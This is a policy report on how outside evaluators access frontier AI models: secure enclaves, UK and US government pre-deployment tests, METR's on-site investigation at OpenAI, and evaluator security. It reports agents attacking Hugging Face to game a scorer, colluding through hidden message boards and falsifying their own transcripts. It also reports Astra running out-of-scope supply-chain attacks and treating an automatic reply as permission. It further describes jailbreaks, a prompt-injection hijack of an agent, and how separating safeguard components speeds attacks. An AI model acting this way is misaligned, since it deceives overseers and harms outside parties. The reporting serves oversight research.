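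The ratio of 4.9 may be too high for GLM-5.1. Protection slowed GLM-5.1 less than the unnamed model in both configurations that have figures for the two models, probably because a large model keeps the GPU busy for longer after each instruction, so the time spent sending instructions matters less. Large batches should have the same effect. In UK AISI's own test, which extracted activations from 1,000 completions by a model with 30 billion weights, vllm-lens was only about 20 per cent slower than ordinary vLLM. McCann-Sayles and Verma do not say how much text their model produced in the reported times or how many prompts it handled at once, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from batching.

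Much of the remaining slowdown also looks avoidable. vLLM can run only the layers with hooks in eager mode and replay recordings for the others. An evaluator who reads one layer in eighty would then lose little speed, although nobody has yet adapted vllm-lens to do this. Even without this change, a factor of five is tolerable for most audits. UK AISI's three lie-detection probes took under six minutes on GLM-5, with 20 GPUs and no enclave. Adding 38 per cent would bring that to about eight minutes, a small delay compared with weeks of contract negotiation.

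### What the demonstration could not test

The weights of GLM-5.1 are public, and its developer, the Chinese company Z.ai, does not seem to have taken part. The demonstration therefore put no secrets at risk, and nobody at a developer had to decide whether an output was safe to release. It involved little of the human work that took up most of the 2024 rehearsal. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside access to the internals of leading models as "highly limited" and dependent on the developer's discretion. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds a gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what anyone has implemented. The demonstration makes it harder for a developer to claim that the computation is impractical, but it gives no evidence that a developer would accept the arrangement.

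Public weights also made it easier to check which model was running. One benefit McCann-Sayles and Verma list is that auditors know they are testing the correct weights. For GLM-5.1, anyone can check this by hashing the published files and comparing the result with the hash in the enclave's report. For a closed model, a hash shows only that the developer used the same file each time, so the edit problem remains, as it did with Gemini. A developer could address it by running its commercial service in enclaves that report the same hash, but that would take much more work than an audit.

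McCann-Sayles and Verma report no attempt to get weights past the egress rules, so their only evidence that the rules work is that they let honest requests through. Trying this on an open model would take few resources and be informative, since the attackers could compare what they extracted with the real weights and no one would be harmed if they succeeded. One team could write a dishonest evaluation that hides pieces of a weight matrix in its scores, and another could try to catch it.

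Tinfoil, which sells the enclaves, published the figures from Pour Demain's tests and had some reason to understate the overhead. But McCann-Sayles and Verma say that it is higher than is typical for confidential computing, and they explain why. The timings also fit how CUDA Graphs work, so they are probably about right. McCann-Sayles and Verma's broader claim that the developer gets a guarantee that its weights are safe is less convincing. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, concludes in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the technology provides significant extra protection but has vulnerabilities and lacks security certifications. These weaknesses matter more here than in the Gemini test, because a developer that used an outside enclave company would be putting its weights on someone else's machines.

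### Research the interface would allow and block

The interface suits evaluators who know what they want to measure. They could train a probe to detect deception from activations inside the enclave and export its accuracy score, or steer a model to be less aware that it is being evaluated and count how often it then breaks its rules. They could also compare which of a model's experts process two different sets of prompts.

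Activation oracles are a harder case. An oracle is a language model trained to answer questions in ordinary words about activations inserted into it. vllm-lens can run one by loading an adapter that turns the model into an oracle. But training the adapter requires gradients for its weights, and the four operations include only gradients for the input. The developer would have to either train the oracle or allow training in the enclave. An oracle's answers are also free text, which is harder to check for hidden data than a single score.

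The interface would prevent researchers from studying the weights themselves, for example by comparing two versions of a model to find what a round of training changed. Sparse dictionary learning would be difficult. Researchers could in principle train a dictionary inside the enclave, but one with 100,000 features for vectors of 6,144 numbers would take up about 2.5 gigabytes, far more than a tight egress limit would allow out. They would have to leave it in the enclave and query it there. Studying individual attention heads would need hooks that vllm-lens lacks.

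Fine-tuning is probably the most serious omission for safety testing. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* lists hazardous knowledge that a developer has failed to remove properly among the things black-box tests cannot reliably detect. A common way to look for it is to retrain the model briefly on related material and see whether the knowledge comes back. Probes can suggest that the knowledge is still there, but retraining shows whether a thief or a determined user could recover it. An enclave could run this test on a temporary copy and delete the copy afterwards. However, the evaluator would briefly control a version of the model that might not refuse any request, and her one-megabyte allowance would hold hundreds of pages of its answers.

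## Pre-deployment access for the British and American government institutes

To find out the worst a model could do, an evaluator needs a version that will not refuse requests, and governments have been among the main recipients of such versions. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, named the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, until June 2025 the US AI Safety Institute) have tested leading models before release since 2024. Apart from the 2024 rehearsal with GPT-2, neither has reported using an enclave for this work. The developer keeps the model on its own servers, and most of the other safeguards are legal agreements and staff vetting.

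### The 2024 agreements and the first joint tests

UK AISI grew out of a taskforce that the British government created in 2023. According to AISI, it had begun pre-deployment testing by February 2024. In April, the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly, share access to them and exchange staff. By October, UK AISI said it had reported results for four models and carried out several pre-deployment tests.

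The American institute belonged to NIST, a standards agency that cannot compel a company to hand over a model. In August 2024 it signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies promised it access to major new models before and after release, and in return it would suggest safety improvements.

The two institutes published the results of their joint test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November 2024 and of OpenAI's o1 on 18 December. By then, customers had been using the Claude model for four weeks and o1 for 13 days, so only the companies could act on the findings before launch.

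With access to bioinformatics tools, Claude matched and sometimes exceeded human experts at interpreting and manipulating DNA and protein sequences, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*. The testers also defeated its safeguards in most cases with publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its rules. The o1 results are harder to interpret. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* mentions reliability and tooling problems specific to o1. A model that misuses an unfamiliar tool may fail a task it could do in a better-adapted set-up, and adapting the set-up takes time.

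The institute published most of its other work without naming the models. Raconteur counts only two detailed evaluations, compared with 22 models that UK AISI tested anonymously. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, put the total at 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Anonymous results can show industry-wide trends without embarrassing any company, but a hospital or bank cannot use them to choose a chatbot.

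When the British institute was renamed in February 2025, the government said the institute would no longer look at bias or freedom of speech, according to *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025). At the same time, the government agreed with Anthropic to explore using Claude in public services, which made it a prospective customer of a company whose models it was testing.

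### Access to the parts of a safeguard

In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with both institutes. These accounts give the fullest descriptions of what the testers received. NIST confirms that the companies made concrete security improvements as a result of the work.

OpenAI gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI found two new security weaknesses in it. An attacker could have combined them with text that hijacks the agent when the agent reads it, taken control of the computer the agent was using, and impersonated the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day.

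In May 2025, UK AISI began working on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI supplied prototypes of unreleased safeguards, model versions that did not refuse requests, and the written reasoning of the automated monitor that checks conversations for danger. It also switched off particular safeguards when UK AISI asked. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen vulnerability reports.

Anthropic gave the institutes several configurations of its models, from unprotected to fully protected. It also gave them documents on how its safeguards worked and live scores from its misuse classifiers. One of the jailbreaks the institutes found led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards, because a patch for that attack would still have allowed similar attacks.

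Access to separate parts of a safeguard makes testing much faster. Suppose, as an invented example, that a dangerous request has to get past the model's own refusal training, a classifier that reads the request and another that reads the answer. If each part independently misses one attack in ten, one attack in 1,000 gets past all three. A tester who sees only the final result needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. If she can switch off two of the parts, she needs only 29 attempts for the same chance of getting past the third.

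Real safeguards probably don't fail independently, since a cipher that confuses one classifier may well confuse the other. A tester who can try them separately and together can measure this overlap. Seeing a classifier's scores also helps. If rewording a request lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.6, the tester knows she is closer to getting past it, even if the system blocked both versions. A criminal would find the same information just as useful, so the companies had good reason to give it only to partners they trusted.

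### Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra

In its 2026 cyber tests, UK AISI turned off the classifiers that block misuse. As a trusted testing partner, the institute can do this itself, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). Anyone who stole its testers' login details would have an unusually capable hacking tool, though the developer could close the account.

UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon afterwards. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes a suite of 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, covering skills such as cryptography and finding flaws in software. GPT-5.5 passed an average of 71.4 per cent of the expert-level tasks, compared with 68.6 per cent for Mythos Preview and 52.4 per cent for the older GPT-5.4.

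UK AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent has to break into. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a 32-step intrusion into a company's network. GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts. This shows that the model can do it, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 3 to 56 per cent, so a test with so few attempts is poor at ranking similar models.

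OpenAI puts GPT-6 Astra at its Critical threshold for cyber capabilities, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Before release, UK AISI tested the model with the classifiers off, entirely inside a simulation, to see whether it would attack targets outside the scope of its task. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack on simulated open-source software in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5.

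Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. The testers must therefore have seen at least some of the model's written reasoning, which developers often hide from customers.

The results show how the model behaves without OpenAI's standard safeguards, which are supposed to block such attacks, so an ordinary customer should not get the same behaviour. They are more relevant to what could happen if the safeguards failed or if OpenAI's own staff ran the model without them. UK AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation, since Astra may have behaved differently after noticing signs that its surroundings were artificial.

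A later round in December 2026 covered Astra and a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, again with cyber safeguards disabled. Both solved UK AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, in every completed run, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Unlike The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended network, Zero Energy has stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advised on the harder ranges, cautions that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that it could escape a capable security team.

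### New safeguards after August 2026

In August 2026 UK AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the live internet during its cyber tests. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, as it normally did in these tests, so that they could download tools and work as a human attacker would. It admits that it did not reconsider this choice quickly enough as models improved. Its general security monitoring detected the actions afterwards, because the institute was not monitoring the evaluation in real time.

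UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. By 1 October it had made three changes and was able to resume most testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It tightened controls on internet access, which staff now have to justify for each evaluation. It introduced real-time monitoring that can flag or block actions outside the task's scope. It also reassessed how it designs evaluations, partly because some agents had wrongly believed that their task had no permitted solution. NCSC helped with the work, and AISI planned an outside review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

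Anthropic also changed its side of the arrangement after its own incidents with a misconfigured test environment, pausing outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models for several weeks. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* describes a classifier Anthropic then added to detect when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gains internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

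Anthropic's new classifier is a useful refinement to the practice of giving testers a model without safeguards. Classifiers that block misuse check whether a request is dangerous, so they have to be off when a tester measures dangerous skills. The new classifier checks where the model is acting, so it can stay on without hiding much of what the model can do. It may still interfere with tests of how well a model escapes from its environment.

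On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published guidance with ten voluntary practices for incidents in training and evaluation. The practices include minimal permissions, machines that testers use once and discard, and a short list of permitted network addresses behind a monitored gateway, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the guidance draws on CAISI's experience running secure tests.

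Tighter containment makes it easier for an agent to notice that it is in a test, because it can reach fewer real websites and people. Hiding the test is also difficult. In April 2026, UK AISI put an open-source agent in a sandbox and tried to conceal where it was running, but the agent identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its operators was.

### The safeguards on each side

Both institutes test models under voluntary agreements with companies. Neither appears to have published the terms that would matter most after a leak, such as how long testers may keep transcripts, who may read them and what a company could do about a breach. Whatever the agreements say, the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for American officials to disclose a company's trade secrets without authorisation, which is a stronger deterrent than a confidentiality clause. Staff at both institutes go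 through government vetting, but the institutes have not said publicly what clearance someone needs to use a model without safeguards.

Public accounts of these tests don't mention any transfer of weights, so the developers almost certainly ran the models on their own machines and gave the institutes an endpoint, an address to which software can send prompts. UK AISI ran the agents' tools in its own virtual machines, separate from the rest of its systems. Access through an endpoint protects the weights about as well as an ordinary commercial interface does, but it gives the institutes' questions no extra protection. UK AISI has some of the most sensitive test material of any evaluator, and it isn't publicly known whether the companies log its prompts or who can read them.

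OpenAI says it safeguards its own development of Astra with isolation, encrypted checkpoints and monitoring of everything its models do, including their reasoning. It is unclear how far the monitoring extends to government testers. If it covered them fully, OpenAI could read a British government test in detail, but if it left them out, stolen credentials might go unnoticed for longer.

Neither institute has published a technical limit, like the egress stage in Pour Demain's design, on what its staff can take away. According to the August disclosure, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert. The same monitoring might catch a careless or dishonest employee, but not one who copied a few jailbreaks into a notebook, because that would create no network traffic.

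Hurel and colleagues, who ran workshops with companies, evaluators and security specialists, list several risks that apply well to government testing. These include credential compromise, in which a thief obtains a tester's login, and access persistence, in which an account keeps working after the test has ended. The researchers assign each countermeasure to the developer, the evaluator or both. Their framework covers private evaluators and independent researchers but not government regulators. Google, which grants outsiders access to its own systems, helped fund the project.

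Developers generally learn the results before the public does. This is sensible when a weakness has not been fixed, as with ChatGPT Agent, where early publication would have helped attackers. Findings also go to national security partners and foreign counterparts, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. It is not publicly known whether a company can ask UK AISI to delay or soften a finding about what its model can do.

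### What the testers could and could not examine

The best-documented rounds differ mainly in how many of the safeguards the developer removed and how much it explained.

| Round | Version of the model | Other access on record |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, late 2024 | Before release | For Claude, the built-in safeguards, which the testers attacked |
| OpenAI's biological safeguards, 2025 | Versions without refusals, or with chosen safeguards off | Unreleased safeguards and the safety monitor's reasoning |
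| Anthropic's safeguards, 2024 to 2025 | From unprotected to fully protected | Safeguard documents and live classifier scores |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Before release, with cyber classifiers off | At least some of the model's written reasoning |

UK AISI has also tested a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 for misaligned behaviour. In July 2026 it reported on attacking the internal monitors that AI companies use to watch their own agents. This access is unusual because customers never encounter those monitors.

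None of the published testing rounds on closed models appears to have included weights, activations, gradients or training data. UK AISI has the skills to use them. It wrote vllm-lens, the plugin that Pour Demain used to read activations, and it has compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging (when a model deliberately does badly on a test). The lie-detection probes described earlier ran on GLM-5, whose weights are public. The institute's research on model internals therefore depends on which models have publicly released weights.

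This restriction does limited harm to tests for dangerous skills. If a model breaks into a well-defended simulated network, evaluators can tell it has the skill without seeing its activations. A failure is weaker evidence that the model can't do it, because it may have lacked the right tools, run out of time or held back. Activations might help to distinguish these explanations. In the Astra test, for example, steering might have shown whether noticing the simulation changed the attack rate.

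Reading a model's written reasoning is a partial substitute, and it may be getting worse. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* acknowledges that auditors need techniques beyond reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, based on the institute's pre-deployment testing, that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. If this continues, testers who can see only text will find it harder to tell a well-behaved model from one that behaves well only because it detects that it is being watched.

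### Short tests and voluntary terms

Critics of the arrangement say testers get too little time. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate some of its latest models, compared with several months in the past. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation, and that it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

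A short test can still include many attempts, because testers can run a hundred attempts at a cyber range at once if the developer provides enough computing power. But testers also need time to find out which tools and instructions bring out a model's abilities, and then to read what it did. UK AISI has found that raising the limit on how much computing an agent may use changes its measured capability. A rushed test with a low computing limit will therefore tend to underestimate a model, which is more dangerous than overestimating it. Neither side has published the length of access for most of the 2026 rounds, so outsiders cannot tell how often this happens.

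Under voluntary terms, a developer can also leave a tester out. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving it to UK AISI first. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release test of an Anthropic model. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with the institute until American authorities had tested them. A senior American official defended this as the policy for every new leading model, because the companies are American.

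UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic had not given Mythos 5.1 to any organisation outside the United States. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* cites an earlier Bloomberg report that Anthropic gave the institute no explanation. De Zoete also said that the institute spoke to its industry partners daily and had tested Astra before release.

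On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute again had access to the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He was confident that testing would continue, but said that a country reliant on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

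CAISI had the opposite problem. It could get the models but lost much of its freedom to publish. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which its director, Chris Fall, said would help it expand its work, according to ExecutiveGov. A month later, White House officials told it to stop issuing public assessments of models while they implemented a new executive order. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that they also had CAISI remove the announcement about the three companies. CAISI continued to test models internally.

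In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). It had still not released the text in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not check what access the framework gives testers or how it protects what they learn.

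By November CAISI had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and no permanent director. Its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials cited in the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's. Some critics fear that officials could alter or mute its findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more money and influence.

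OpenAI has urged the US government to preserve CAISI and increase its funding, so at least one developer seems to value being tested by a specialist body. David Sacks, who has advised the White House on AI, warned that an overzealous testing process could delay products and hold back innovation, whoever ran it. Voluntary terms avoid much of that delay and make it easier for companies to share sensitive details, such as how their safeguards fail. But they make the public depend on a company's willingness to be tested and, in the American case, on the government's willingness to report what it found.

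### CAISI's agreement with OpenMined

CAISI has also begun research on technical controls that might partly replace trust. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), released on 27 March, announced a cooperative research and development agreement with OpenMined, the nonprofit behind PySyft. American law created these agreements to let federal laboratories share staff, equipment and knowledge with outside partners. The laboratory cannot pay the partner, but it can protect the partner's trade secrets from disclosure.

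The two organisations plan to develop ways of evaluating AI when the data, the model or the test questions must stay confidential, which NIST says may be for reasons of intellectual property, data protection or national security. NIST intends to use the findings for voluntary standards, including standards for measuring whether AI makes workers more productive. Measuring productivity is closer to the LinkedIn pilot than to a test of Astra's hacking skills, since the confidential material would often be an employer's records of its staff and their work.

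A successful project could still help with pre-deployment tests by hiding CAISI's questions from the developer and limiting what CAISI could take away. This would require the developer's cooperation as well as PySyft, as the Gemini test showed when Google had difficulty with the allowlist.

CAISI and OpenMined have not published any results. The White House's halt on model assessments may not cover research on methods, and CAISI did help publish the October guidance on incidents. OpenMined has worked with the British government for longer, and says it was one of 11 organisations that had partnered with the British taskforce by late 2023, before the taskforce became UK AISI. Neither institute has yet reported using PySyft to test an unreleased model.

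## Working on the developer's premises: METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, about 700 of its AI agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 agents found a way to leave one another messages, which they used to look for ways to cheat on the test.

OpenAI invited three researchers to its premises because the evidence they needed was in its records of what its agents had already done. Sending prompts to a model from outside, as government testers mostly do, would have been little use. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from the nonprofit METR. Ryan Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, and worked under a contract with METR. The three spent six days on site and published their findings on 26 August as METR's *Brief independent investigation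 of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

### The terms

On 29 July, METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions for the team to answer: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last one. The other six resembled ones METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind.

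| Control | Terms of the investigation |
|---|---|
| Presence on site | Three visits between 29 July and 16 August, six days in all |
| Period under study | 26 June to 13 July, set by OpenAI |
| Records | About 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including their unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from their main message board |
| Further data | Only on request, with no direct access to OpenAI's systems |
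| Staff | In-depth conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
| Tools | OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, with about $400,000 of free computing credits |
| Main model involved | No querying |
| Publication | OpenAI could remove any non-public information, apart from an outline of the scope and terms |

METR took no payment, in line with its usual policy, which allows free credits. The credits mattered because the team relied on AI to read the transcripts. OpenAI's misuse classifiers initially interfered with this work, and the company then supplied one version of Sol without the cyber classifiers and another with its safeguards removed.

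The raw material seems to have stayed on OpenAI's systems. The team began writing on site, and the morning after the first visit OpenAI sent the partial draft and some supporting material to the researchers' outside accounts. OpenAI's staff thus controlled what could leave, as the egress stage does in Pour Demain's design, but they judged the material by its content instead of counting bits.

### How the evidence grew

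The original plan was for a single two-day visit. OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more, and the full copy of the message board arrived late on the last day. The team reported that it could not draw confident conclusions because it did not know how OpenAI had chosen the transcripts or what was missing. On 3 August the team proposed a broader set of records. OpenAI said that assembling them would take too long and invited the team back to work on the existing records.

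During the second visit, the researchers tested how complete their records were by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and trying to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the team could trace only three of those to an agent. OpenAI repeated the check on about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity. It then searched for every transcript that mentioned the board's address and offered the team this much larger set. In a new sample of 100 messages, the team found the exact action that had produced 93 and probably identified the agent responsible for another six.

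This check also gave some protection against a company hiding something. If OpenAI had held back an agent's transcript, that agent's messages would still have been on the board, with no transcript to match them. To hide the agent completely, OpenAI would have had to delete its messages and other agents' replies to them. The protection was imperfect because OpenAI supplied both records, and an agent that never used the board would appear in neither if OpenAI held back its transcript.

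The larger set also changed the findings. The team learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts by appearing to run one command while running another. At least 96 transcripts contained such entries, all of them small and obvious tests. The researchers also learned that PHASEONE, a word that kept appearing in the messages, was the name of an agent, not a stage in a project as they had thought. If the work had ended after two days as planned, the public account would have been based on a minority of the evidence.

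### Reading with the company's own model

Most transcripts were very long, often millions of tokens. If the average were three million, the whole set would come to about four billion tokens, which would take one person nearly a century to read full-time. The team therefore had Sol search the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as an agent deceiving people or helping other agents to its own disadvantage. OpenAI raised the limit on how fast the team could use Sol from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. On the same assumed average, this would cut the time for one pass through the transcripts from more than an hour and a half to about ten minutes.

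Sol made mistakes that the researchers did not notice for some time. It once overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description. Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the team had a second Sol agent review the case, the second agent suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying.

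About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack were also copies of Sol. The researchers noticed no deliberate lies in Sol's analysis but say they might have missed some. They could have checked a sample with another company's model, but this would probably have meant sending OpenAI's confidential transcripts to a competitor.

### What the team could and could not establish

The team established the scale of the collaboration and concluded that the agents had probably attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Many of the agents had received tasks that could not be solved in the intended way, and they were looking for a way to cheat that would fool the scorer. Their reasoning often showed that they knew the attack was outside their task. The team found between three and six agents in the whole set that briefly considered alerting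 a human, but none did.

It was harder to find out why the agents behaved like this. About 95 per cent of them were copies of an unreleased research model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated, encrypted and closed to its own researchers after the incident. With access to the model, the team could have replayed a transcript up to the point where an agent found the message board, changed one detail and seen whether the agent still joined the attack. Transcripts alone show only what the agents did in one set of circumstances, a limitation LinkedIn's logs shared. The agreement also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

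The dates excluded relevant events. OpenAI has said publicly that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that they continued to compromise its own infrastructure after 13 July. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the machines hosting it. The team thinks it unlikely that the agents altered the messages but cannot rule it out.

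The quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in and the company's response were also out of scope. OpenAI published its own report on the same day, and the team had neither seen it in advance nor checked its claims. METR's account therefore includes no independent assessment of whether OpenAI has fixed the problem.

### Redaction and the statement about it

OpenAI reviewed successive drafts and sent back comments or redactions four times. Citing intellectual property, it also limited the public version to thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. The team's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100. In the public version, the researchers paraphrased the others in curly brackets. OpenAI may have been concerned that competitors could learn from the reasoning, for example about how it trains its models.

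Some redactions limit how far outsiders can check the analysis. For example, the team calculated that 7.5 per cent of activity had disappeared when the agents' machines reset to an earlier state, but considered this too high and published an estimate of 3 to 4 per cent. OpenAI removed the team's reasons, so readers have to trust its judgement. OpenAI also removed some background on how the main model was trained and used, which would matter to anyone trying to explain the model's behaviour.

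METR guarded against misleading redactions with a statement on the first page that, except where the text notes a redaction, OpenAI removed "no additional information that was important to our conclusions". If OpenAI had removed something important and refused to let the team describe the gap, the team would have had to disclose that in the statement. This lets a company protect a trade secret without letting it remove a damaging finding unnoticed. But the statement covers only the team's conclusions on the seven agreed questions, and it reflects the researchers' own view of what was important. It does not cover the redacted background on the model's training, because the text notes that redaction.

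### How independent was it?

Under the terms, OpenAI chose the investigators, the dates and the records, and could remove anything it had not already made public. Outside experts have also raised concerns about developers' control over evaluation in general. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI decide who reviews them.

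METR describes a subtler pressure that came from its dependence on good relationships with AI companies. Its researchers knew that a report OpenAI disliked might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. They say this affected their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, and that they changed the emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but they stand by their substantive conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this, though readers can't tell which passages would otherwise have been harsher.

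Both groups nonetheless call the investigation an excellent precedent. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) thanks OpenAI for the data and the conversations with staff, and lists what the agreement excluded. OpenAI later presented the investigation as part of years of work with outside evaluators, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

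The team's independence is clearest in its findings. It told OpenAI that the data it had been given was inadequate, showed by how much, and received far more. It also published an unflattering account of how OpenAI's agents behaved. It had much less independence in deciding what to investigate, and it could not have insisted on a third visit if OpenAI had been less forthcoming. The investigation is therefore a good source on the agents but a weak one on the company.

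### The evaluator as a target

An evaluator that works for several developers holds confidential information from all of them, and in February METR (2026) described its precautions. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even in private conversations. Only the researchers evaluating a model can see what it writes. Staff practise answering awkward questions. METR also lists possible slips, such as naming a project in a calendar entry that shows on a meeting-room display, or confirming that METR does not have access to a model, which lets people work out which models it does have.

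In a security update on 31 August, METR (2026) disclosed two incidents from earlier in the year. The update divides company data into four categories:

- material that METR has already published
- unpublished results from public models, and keys for using those models
- outputs from private models or with hidden reasoning, and keys to private models or models without safeguards
- highly sensitive information, such as a model's architecture, training methods or release date

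In March, a researcher ran AI agents on a personal cloud machine that held a key to METR's account for public models. An AI-written program was supposed to require visitors to log in, but a flaw turned off this check without warning. An attacker found the machine, asked one of the agents for the key and used it for three weeks. The usage would have cost about $600,000, but the developer had given METR free credits.

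METR was slow to notice partly because its evaluations normally use huge amounts of computing and produce many odd error messages. Because the credits were free, METR also had no bill that might have alerted it, and the key had no spending limit. Companies and evaluators prefer free credits to payment because credits seem less likely to compromise an evaluator's independence, so other evaluators may also lack these warnings.

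In May, METR learned that hackers were targeting it, possibly to gain access to leading models. Around the same time, METR had accidentally left one of its databases open to queries through a public website. The database should have held only results from public models, but some sensitive outputs had ended up there by mistake. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. The hackers had briefly tried the same entry point, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or read any unpublished data.

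METR's internal barriers worked in March because the careless researcher had no access to sensitive models. If the stolen key had given access to a model without safeguards, the thief could have used it for three weeks. In May, the barrier failed because someone had put data in the wrong place, and METR had to rely on the attackers not noticing it.

METR has since separated its public websites from its internal systems, hired a security lead and introduced security reviews for programs that researchers want to put online. It has added spending alerts where it can, expanded its logging and made its credentials expire sooner. It showed the update to several AI companies before publication and made minor changes to the wording.

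Working on a developer's premises avoids much of this risk because the evaluator does not need to store the transcripts or hold the keys. It does not prevent evaluators from taking what they remember to the next company.

### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to taking in outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it happened much earlier in development. METR and Redwood arrived after the incident, so they could explain it but were too late to prevent it.

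Anthropic placed its first team in October. The company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it will let evaluators see the material and report their conclusions. Six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same system access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture.

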